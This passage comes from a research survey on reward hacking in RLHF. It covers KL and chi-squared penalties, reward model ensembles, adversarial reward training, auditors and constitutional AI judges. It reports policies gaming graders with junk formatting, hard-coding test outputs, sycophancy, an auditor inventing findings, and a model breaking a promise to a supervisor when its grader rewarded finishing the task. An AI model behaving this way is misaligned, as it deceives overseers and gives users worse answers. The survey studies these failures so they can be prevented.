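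*Correlated Proxies* proves a guarantee based on this measure. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the starting policy's responses, and let $G_{\text{proxy}}$ and $G_{\text{true}}$ be the policy's gains in each, measured in standard deviations. Then

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the correlation is 0.8 and $\chi^2$ is 1, true reward cannot fall as long as the proxy gain exceeds 0.6 standard deviations. This guarantee holds even if errors depend on quality, but the developer has to know the correlation to use it. When the right-hand side is negative, true reward may still fall.

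In the paper's RLHF experiment, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, using a penalty mattered much more than whether it was KL or chi-squared. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference between those last two scores is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

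For agents that take many steps, it can matter more whether the penalty compares policies by their individual decisions or by the combinations of situation and action they reach. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy could stay close to the starting policy in each decision and still push patients' glucose far outside the healthy range, because small reductions in insulin added up. A KL penalty on individual decisions gave a true reward of −73,400, slightly worse than the starting policy's −72,600. A chi-squared penalty on the combinations of glucose level and dose that the policy reached gave −47,600. For a chatbot that writes one response to a fixed prompt, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent.

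Some alternatives to KL allow behavior that a KL penalty rules out. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of responses. A limit of 1% would let a policy write a catastrophic response 1% of the time even if the starting policy never wrote it. A KL penalty would keep the probability of that response at zero.

### Limiting the score or the selection

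A simpler defence against extreme errors is to clip each response's score. In the heavy-tailed example with a threshold of 1,000, clipping scores at 5 would reduce the extreme responses' contribution from about 15 points to 0.05. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can misrepresent the goal when the true stakes are extreme. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one. For a chatbot, clipping could erase the difference between a rude reply and a dangerous one. Clipping also does not correct wrong rankings. In Gans's example, strong optimisation made the policy worse even though every score lay between 0.36 and 0.64.

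Another option is to limit how much more likely any response can become. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, do this when choosing among sampled responses, without further training. Their method aims for the policy that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y)-\lambda(x)}{\beta}\right\}$$

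where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Probability now rises in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. If scores run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, no response can become more than 11 times as likely as before. Under a KL penalty of the same strength, the limit is about 22,000 times. The method is pessimistic because it treats high scores on rare responses as unreliable.

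To apply it, the system samples many responses, estimates $\lambda(x)$ from their scores, and accepts each response with a probability proportional to its weight until it has one to return. Extra samples make the result more precise without optimising harder. Ordinary best-of-*n* has no such separation. Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constants and logarithms, its shortfall from a good policy is at most

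$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

where $C$ measures how rare the good policy's responses are under the starting policy, and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on the starting policy's responses. The first term shrinks as more samples turn up better responses, but the second grows as they turn up more errors. With a well-chosen $\beta$ and enough samples, the pessimistic method's shortfall is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, and drawing still more samples does not weaken this guarantee.

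The researchers tested both methods on school mathematics problems, drawing up to 8,192 responses from a small model, Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest reward model, best-of-*n* lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-*n* raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences on other tasks were also not statistically significant, and the researchers reported results for the best value of $\beta$. Pessimism therefore seems most useful as protection against a poor reward model.

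### What a tight limit costs

Any limit on how far a policy can move from its starting point also blocks good changes. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, a policy restricted to 1 nat of divergence can improve by at most 1.4 standard deviations of response quality, compared with 4 at 8 nats, although how much of the allowed divergence is worth using depends on the amount of comparison data.

Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics show both the drawback and the benefit of keeping the policy close to its starting point. They rewarded policies either with a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format or with a small AI judge that could see the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

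| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, which was hard to exploit, the smaller policy scored 8 points lower when the penalty was applied, and the larger one hardly changed. With the judge, the larger policy's accuracy fell sharply when there was no penalty. Policies trained without the penalty learned to trigger errors in the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

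Developers' choices partly follow this pattern. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models used a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind two open models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have since dropped it when training with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), a small penalty moderately reduced collapse in one 1.5-billion-parameter model that was rewarded for its own certainty. For learned reward models, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the penalty as typical, with the reward given at the end of a response and the penalty spread over its tokens. These sources do not establish whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google still use one for their leading models.

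## Can a reward model be repaired or updated faster than it is exploited?

Developers can delay exploitation, and in some experiments a repaired reward model took two to three times as much training to exploit as an ordinary one. But every repair researchers have tested leaves some errors in place, mainly those that several reward models or the raters share.

### Several reward models instead of one

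A policy can exploit an accidental error more easily when it is trained against one reward model than against five. Developers can therefore train several reward models on the same comparisons, with different random seeds, and combine their scores. Averaging weakens any error that only one model makes. Taking the minimum is stricter, because a response then scores highly only if every model rates it highly. If five models score a response 6, 5, 5, 5 and −1, the average is 4 and the minimum is −1. A compromise is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average.

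Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules with a gold reward model. Under best-of-*n* sampling, taking the minimum or penalising disagreement practically eliminated over-optimisation and improved the results by up to 70%. Under reinforcement learning, both rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty.

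In the same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles beat a single reward model, whether their members came from separately pretrained language models or differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Those with separately pretrained members worked better. But policies still found responses that every member overrated, because the members made similar errors.

A rough calculation shows why shared errors matter so much. Suppose each of five reward models overrates 1% of a policy's responses, independently of the others. All five overrate the same response only once in ten billion, so using the lowest of the five scores solves the problem. Now suppose the models also share a bias that makes them all overrate another 0.1% of responses. Taking the lowest score doesn't correct that bias, however many models with the same bias are added, and best-of-1,000 sampling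 will usually draw at least one of those responses.

Disagreement between reward models is also a poor guide to quality among ordinary responses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared the disagreement between two reward models with a gold score. The correlation was −0.05 for a policy's usual responses and −0.70 for responses chosen to make the two models disagree strongly. Strong disagreement is a useful warning, but penalising every small disagreement may only add noise to training.

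### Uncertainty inside one model

Running five large reward models is expensive, so some researchers build uncertainty into a single one. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace the usual final layer with a sum over hidden features:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k$$

Here $\theta_k$ is how strongly feature $k$ appears in the response, and $\Phi_k$ is the feature's weight, which is the same for every response. Neither can be negative. The model learns a probability distribution for each instead of a fixed value, and training penalises distributions that are far from a prior that favours values near zero. This is meant to keep a few features that matter and push the weights of incidental cues, such as length, towards zero. Since no feature can subtract from the score, the model has to represent harm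 as the absence of something good.

The table gives accuracy for reward models that Duan and colleagues built from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with 40,000 comparisons. The middle column gives accuracy on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Reward model | Held-out comparisons | Helpful, honest, harmless | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 64.5% |
| Ensemble | 69.9% | 72.2% | 65.2% |
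| Bayesian non-negative | 74.2% | 83.6% | 72.5% |

The method also reduced length bias. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12, but accuracy rose only from about 34% to 36%. The model still scored the wrong response higher nearly two thirds of the time.

The evidence about policies is weaker. Duan and colleagues trained two policies against a larger version of the model and report average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points on eight standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. However, the averages they print for the untrained policies don't match the eight scores listed for each. The gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points when recomputed from those scores. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, two human experts preferred one of the trained policies 51% of the time and its untrained version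 31% of the time. An ordinary reward model might also have improved the policy, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the Bayesian one.

### Finding the failures first

Instead of waiting for a policy to exploit a reward model, a developer can train another policy to do so deliberately and then correct the errors it finds. Bukharin and colleagues call their version Adv-RM. It needs a target reward model $r_1$ and a second reward model $r_2$, both rescaled to have the same mean and spread. An adversarial policy starts as an ordinary chat model and learns by reinforcement learning to maximise

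$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the chat model's own responses to the prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. The policy is therefore rewarded for finding responses that the target scores high and the second model scores very low.

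The weight $\lambda$ has to be well above 1, and Bukharin and colleagues tried values from 8 to 12. Suppose the two models score one response 4 and 1, and another 1 and −1. With equal weights, the first response gets a higher reward (4 − 1 = 3) than the second (1 + 1 = 2), although both models rate the first as good. With $\lambda$ at 10, the first gets 4 − 10 = −6 and the second gets 1 + 10 = 11. When the researchers used equal weights, their success rate fell from 93% to 16%.

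The researchers then keep only the responses that beat the threshold and cause disagreement more than 1.96 standard deviations above the level for ordinary responses. Each becomes the rejected half of a new training pair. The preferred half is an ordinary response to the same prompt with an above-average score, so nobody has to label the pairs. The researchers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack that model too. After two rounds, the attack no longer works.

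The attacks succeeded against leading reward models, even though the adversarial policy had only 8 billion parameters and the largest target had 340 billion. The table shows how often a judge preferred the ordinary response when the target had scored the adversarial one higher.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Reward, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
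| Nemotron-4-Reward, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Each target model had its own weakness. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, one overlooked nonsense in long answers, and one overrated text without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, partly because the method looks for responses on which two models disagree. The 24% figure is lower because Llama 405B had to prefer the ordinary response in both orders of presentation, but some of the adversarial responses may also have fooled Llama 405B, which is a reason to be cautious about automated checks.

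Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. In the experiments with a gold reward model, though, the best policy was only slightly better than before. The repair mainly prevented the later decline. It raised the RewardBench score only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a developer looking at that benchmark alone would have missed most of the benefit.

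Adv-RM takes about three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF (672 GPU-hours against 224 in these experiments). Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse, possibly because the pairs were too similar. Because the search depends on disagreement between two reward models, it misses any bad response that both overrate.

### Repairing a reward model for both goals

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) tests a related method, REFORM, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. REFORM looks for good responses that the reward model underrates as well as bad ones that it overrates.

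To find overrated responses, the method trains a policy on the comparisons with every label reversed, so that it tends to write what raters rejected. At each step, this policy proposes its most likely next tokens, and the method picks the one that most raises the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. To find underrated responses, the method uses a policy trained on the correct labels and picks the tokens that most lower the score. It does this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently. If a generated response reverses the ranking, the method adds it to the data with the correct label and retrains the reward model.

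The training set grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. Accuracy on the 512 unaltered test pairs fell from 63.28% before the repair to 62.69% after it, a difference of three pairs. The repaired model performed better on average when the researchers padded responses, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, but slightly worse when they put harmful words in capitals.

The repair barely reduced ordinary accuracy on mixed data. However, the robustness tests focus on harmful wording, so they provide little evidence about whether the reward model still recognises a useful answer in an unfamiliar style. The main experiments with trained policies use BeaverTails, a safety dataset, rather than the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that their method makes a reward model robust in general, since no search through text can find every failure.

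### A detector beside the frozen score

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a second network, the auditor, to detect when a policy is exploiting it. The auditor takes the reward model's internal activations as input and estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuinely good. They train a "hacker" policy to earn high scores while evading the auditor's detection, and keep training the auditor on the hacker's latest attempts.

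Beigi and colleagues then freeze the auditor and train an ordinary policy on

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = r(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

with $\gamma$ set to 2 or 3. On a test set of high-scoring responses, the auditor gave genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and exploitative ones 0.21. With $\gamma$ at 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.71 at the first probability and 0.04 at the second. The rule only works if scores are positive. Multiplying a negative score by a small number moves it up towards zero, so the gate would reward a policy for being caught.

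The study compares most of the available defences on the same models. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing tests through tricks such as hard-coding the expected output.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
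| No defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% |
| Ensemble average | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% |
| Retraining on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

Most of the defences reduced sycophancy but also made the policy considerably less helpful, whereas the auditor preserved nearly all of its helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues argue that Adv-RM does less well on sycophancy because its two reward models learned the same bias from the same data, so they don't disagree about it. They also argue that the auditor outperforms retraining because it checks every response throughout training, while a policy can eventually get around a one-off repair.

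That lead may also arise because the researchers checked the auditor's examples of genuine responses against a separate measure of success for each task, which gave it information that the original preference labels lacked. The paper's detection figures for sycophancy also seem inconsistent. The auditor wrongly flagged 6.8% of one class and missed 8.6% of the other, which implies that it would rank a random genuine response above a random exploit at least 85% of the time. The paper reports 82%, so the two results presumably come from different sets of responses.

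Even with the auditor, the policy gamed its coding tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning. The auditor is also one more frozen network for the policy to exploit. Beigi and colleagues expect it to resist exploitation because the hacker tried harder to fool it than an ordinary policy would. That is plausible for training runs like theirs, but a longer run or a more capable policy could find exploits that the hacker never tried.

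### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

The most direct repair is to have people compare replies from the current policy. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in a roughly weekly cycle. They trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its replies, added these comparisons to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies less varied, so they gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

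To check whether the improvement came only from having more data, they also trained two reward models on about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. The first reward model used only comparisons from early models. The second used an even split from early models, best-of-*n* sampling and policies trained by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained against the second reward model, so the source of the comparisons mattered, not just the number.

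Gao and colleagues used their formula for the rise and fall of true quality to predict how much repeated updating should help. Suppose a policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round covers $d/k$ and gains $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right)$, so all $k$ rounds together gain

$$R_k(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

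Using $k$ rounds instead of a single frozen reward model adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gain. With the earlier example values, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the largest gain from a single reward model is 0.74, at a distance of 7.4. Over the same distance, two rounds would gain 1.25 and four would gain 1.76. At a distance of 20, a policy trained against one frozen model has lost everything it gained, while one trained over four rounds would still be 2.8 points ahead of the starting policy.

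The prediction assumes that the distances covered in successive rounds add up, and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, so that each new reward model is as good for the new policy as the first was for the original one. The second assumption may be optimistic, since Bai and colleagues found that pairs of good responses are harder to rank. The formula also implies unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds, which can't be right, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail below some minimum distance. Updating also doesn't recover the losses already included in $\alpha$, such as those from noise.

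In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf and colleagues (2025) simulated repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation became milder from round to round as the learned reward models came closer to the gold one, but the gains began to level off after three rounds and over-optimisation never disappeared.

They also found that restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, although it limits how far the policy can improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. This complicates Gao and colleagues' calculation, which assumes that every round continues from the last. If a policy has already learned to exploit errors in an earlier reward model, training with a better one has to undo that behaviour before the policy can improve further.

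### Updating without new labels

People cannot compare responses after every training step, but a reward model can be updated that often if it needs no new labels. Huang and colleagues, who described the policy that learned to apologise persistently, propose a method of this kind called R2M. It gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are the policy's internal activations as it processes a response. These change as the policy changes, so they carry information about its shift that the text alone may not.

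The large language model inside the reward model stays frozen. A small added module selects relevant information from the policy's hidden states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the response, giving the new information more weight as training goes on. After each policy update, the method pairs the highest-scoring response to each prompt, labeled as preferred, with the lowest-scoring one, labeled as rejected, and trains the added module and the final scoring layer on these pairs. An extra term in the loss spreads out the scores when the responses to a prompt have become too similar to tell apart.

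The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with one reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9% |
| Frozen | 28.4% |
| Frozen, after extra training on labelled pairs | 30.5% |
| Scoring layer updated, without hidden states | 31.0% |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% |
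| R2M | 34.5% |

The policy's answers were also shorter than with the frozen reward model, so padding doesn't explain the gain. Replacing the hidden states with noise removed the benefit, which suggests that the hidden states contain useful information. The reward model's accuracy on a held-out set of comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

A reward model can improve by learning from its own scores because the highest- and lowest-scoring responses usually differ more in quality than a random pair, so the model is more likely to have ranked them correctly. This reasoning fails once a policy has found an error, since the highest-scoring response may be the one that exploits it. If the reward model overrates apologies, R2M will label the apologetic response as the better one and may push its score higher still. The hidden states might help the model distinguish such responses, but the labels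 would not identify which ones were bad.

### Errors that the raters share

New human labels correct a reward model that overrates apologies, provided that raters dislike the apologies. The labels reduce the model's errors but not the raters' own. Wen and colleagues' policies misled human evaluators who worked under a time limit. If those evaluators compared more answers under the same limit, their labels would mostly teach the reward model to reward persuasive mistakes more reliably.

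Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, show the difficulty for the simpler case in which raters approve or reject one response at a time. Let $p$ be the probability that a response is truly good, $\mu$ the chance that raters reject a good response, and $\nu$ the chance that they approve a bad one. The rate of approval is then

$$P(\text{approve}) = (1-\mu-\nu)\,p + \nu$$

An approval rate of 60% could mean that $p$ is 0.6 and raters make no mistakes, or that $p$ is 0.5 and raters approve all good responses and a fifth of bad ones. Collecting more ratings measures the 60% more precisely but cannot distinguish the two explanations. Telling them apart generally requires at least a few labels known to be correct.

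Pan and colleagues use a small set of trusted labels to estimate how error rates vary from one response to another, then correct the training loss. On a safety dataset with artificially corrupted labels, the reward model explained 80.3% of the variation in the correct labels, compared with 65.2% after ordinary training. The best method without any trusted labels reached 76.9%, so much of the careless noise can be removed without them. But the noise was simulated, and the trusted labels came from the dataset's original annotations. If those annotators had a blind spot, the method would preserve it. To correct that, a developer needs better judgements, not just more of them, for example from experts with enough time to check the facts.

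### How long a score can stay frozen

With ensembles, adversarial training and the auditor, the policy still trains against a fixed score. These methods allow more training before the policy exploits the score's errors, so they are most useful between rounds of new labels. How well a frozen reward model holds up depends on how far the policy moves before the next round, rather than how many days pass. A weekly update may be enough if the policy changes slowly, but far too late if it finds an exploit in an afternoon.

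Someone who downloads a finished reward model and never updates it is in the weakest position. The reward model may be a poor match for their policy, as Malik and colleagues found, and Adv-RM's results show that a small policy can find errors in a reward model forty times its size. Attacking the reward model with a policy similar to the one it will train would at least reveal some of its weaknesses before training starts.

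A single score for helpfulness and harmlessness can also go out of date faster for one than for the other. Ordinary users supply helpfulness comparisons as they talk to a new policy, but harmlessness comparisons require people to keep inventing attacks on it. Anthropic's final batch in 2022 had no new harmlessness comparisons. Although the reward model was updated each week, its harmlessness data still came from conversations with much earlier policies.

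## Do AI judges that follow written rules avoid the same failures?

Written rules make a reward easier to inspect and correct, but a policy can still exploit the mistakes of the language model that applies them. A capable policy may also learn to infer what its judge rewards, and better rules alone do not remove that risk.

### From written rules to a number

A language model can act as a judge if its prompt contains a request, one or more responses and a standard to apply. The simplest judge grades a single response on a scale. A pairwise judge picks the better of two responses, so developers can reward a policy for beating a reference response. A rubric judge grades a response on many narrow criteria separately, and a weighted sum combines the grades, as in Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards. Judges that write out their reasoning or verdict as text are often called generative reward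 models.

A scalar reward model learns its standard from thousands of comparisons, so changing the standard usually means collecting new comparisons. A developer can change an AI judge's standard by editing a sentence in its written rules, but the judge's training still determines how it interprets words such as "harmful" and "clear". Wang and colleagues argue that AI feedback replaces a compressed version of human values with another model's approximation of them, and that a policy can learn to produce outputs that model's biases favor.

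### Constitutional AI

Anthropic developed an influential early version. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a language model to label harmlessness but kept human labels for helpfulness. They first had a helpful chat model answer red-teaming prompts, criticise its answers according to a written principle, and revise them. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions.

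The fine-tuned model generated two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model then answered a multiple-choice question about which response was better under one of 16 principles, drawn at random. One principle favoured the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model's probabilities for the two options, scaled to sum to 1, became the label. For example, if option A had a probability of 0.3 and option B 0.1, the label was a 75% chance that A was better.

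The researchers combined 182,831 of these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained one ordinary reward model on all of them. The rules shaped the AI labels, but the policy still trained against a single score from a frozen model.

At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers found the resulting policies less harmful than policies trained on human labels for both goals. The new policies also almost never gave evasive refusals. This doesn't show that AI labels were better than human ones in general, because the two sets of labels reflected different standards. The crowdworkers who produced the human harmlessness labels had not been told to mark down evasive replies, but those who judged the finished policies had. People labelling under the new standard might have produced equally good training data.

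Over-training still made some policies answer harmful prompts too harshly, or add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to red-teaming prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

Letting the feedback model reason first caused another problem. Its reasoning usually settled on one option, which pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 99% label corresponds to a score gap of 4.6 points, while a 60% label corresponds to a gap of only 0.4.

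### Do explicit criteria help?

Recent evidence on accuracy is mixed. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge beat the leading scalar model in mathematics but scored lower on safety and on average. That test compares a general chatbot with a specialised reward model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of written criteria. Giving reasons doesn't guarantee that a judge is reliable, either. Lai and colleagues found that judges often reached the right verdict for a poor reason, and that this predicted worse policies.

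In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of explicit criteria for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into a rubric of 329 items, such as overstating certainty or facilitating harmful acts. About 60% concerned being helpful or avoiding harm. For their experiments, they kept 89 items that varied enough between responses to be informative or that they planned to adjust.

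The researchers had each of three open models, with 12 to 20 billion parameters, grade candidate responses on the rubric and rank them according to the constitution. They fitted the weights so that the weighted sum of the grades reproduced the rankings. They then changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and fine-tuned the model on those responses.

Raising the weight on helpfulness made all three models more helpful but more harmful, including on categories of harmful request that the researchers had left out of training. A rubric therefore lets a developer adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without collecting new comparisons, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. The experiment was likely to find a trade-off because the researchers used only prompts for which an existing dataset rated the more helpful response as less safe.

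The rubric was more useful for finding a mistake. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the weight fitted to one model's rankings rewarded it. An ordinary reward model would spread that preference across billions of parameters, but here it was a single positive number, which Gaebler and colleagues could replace with a penalty. The penalty substantially reduced how much the trained models' ratings of a text depended on whether the user claimed to like it.

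To detect sycophancy, the judge compared the response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and graded how much the substance changed. It needed the comparison because a response that agrees with the user may be sincere.

A rubric can also prevent a reward model from learning some biases. When the researchers added gender stereotypes to the preference labels for job recommendations, policies trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias, while those trained with rubric rewards changed little. The rubric recorded whether a response treated men and women differently but not which group benefited, so the fitted reward could not directly favour the stereotype.

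AI judges that follow written rules still make grading errors, and giving a rule more weight can make the effects of those errors worse. Suppose two reviews have true sycophancy levels of 1 and 2, but the judge grades them 2 and 1. Any penalty on sycophancy then favours the more sycophantic review, and a larger penalty favours it by a wider margin. A policy may also exploit any behaviour that the rubric leaves out.

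Gaebler and colleagues chose from fixed sets of candidates instead of using reinforcement learning to train a policy for high scores. Their results show that the weights control behaviour under mild optimisation, but not whether a rubric holds up under stronger optimisation. The researchers cite other work in which policies exploited rubric items.

### Judges that reward empty work

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately: one measured how concerning the findings were, and the other gave a yes-or-no reward on models with a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established.

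A judge that compared two investigations of the same model was harder to exploit, perhaps because an invented finding looks weaker beside a real one. The researchers still had to include models with nothing to find in training to keep false alarms low. Their best auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model.

Without any criteria, a judge can reward absurd answers. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a 2-billion-parameter model rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the ratings as its reward. Across 60 runs, the results ranged from claims of human feelings to answers that said only that they were complete and deserved full marks. This was a toy project with few controls, and even before training, more than half of the model's single-number ratings were 9s. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL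 Training* trained models on four artificial tasks with loopholes, including one on self-evaluation, and found that the models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

Clear rules don't help much when the judge can't tell whether a response follows them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, on short constitutions that included rules to be honest, to avoid harm and to prefer certain cheeses. The last stage used reinforcement learning, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging each answer against the constitution. By the end, the policies almost always chose the listed cheeses. On a test of lying about factual questions, they lied less after the earlier stages, but the rate returned close to its original level after training against the judge. One possible reason is that the judge can see which cheese an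 answer prefers, but a lie can look just like an honest mistake or a true statement.

The researchers then deliberately rewarded the policies for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Constitutional training slowed the rise in harmful answers but did not prevent it. After 60 steps, the constitution-trained policies gave seriously harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By 120 steps, the two were about equal. The rate of seriously harmful answers still reached 65% when the constitution judge continued to score some of the other prompts. The constitution-trained policies preceded 92% of their harmful answers with reasoning that their rules did not apply, for example because an improvised blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this for 34%.

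### When a policy models its grader

A policy can exploit a blind spot in the process that scores it without having any representation of that process. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always adds a command to skip difficult software tests. The model may have learned this as a narrow habit, just as another policy learns to write long answers.

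They use the broader term *reward-seeking* for when a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one of their tests, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

If a policy has merely learned a habit of using a command that skips tests, developers can stop rewarding the command, and further training can remove the habit. A reward-seeking policy may instead respond to the same correction by learning more about what the grader checks. It can also behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour, so ordinary evaluations may not distinguish it from a policy that does what its developers intend.

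To separate the two, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that treated the grader's preference as an established fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would not work well, because the model might disbelieve it or recognise a test.

A single belief would still be ambiguous. If a model learns that its grader likes a coding style and then adopts that style, it may have inferred that users like it too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite sets of documents. In one, the grader preferred style $f$ and users preferred the alternative. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The measure of reward-seeking is

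$$\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers } f \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when users prefer } f$$

A positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. Other versions replaced users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.

They applied the method to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

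The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a similar change in honesty. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while leaders wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty while leaders wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

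| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late model had already broken the promise at about the same high rate before reading any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed most when it believed the grader valued honesty. Its good behaviour in that case depended on the grader, even though the documents claimed OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished.

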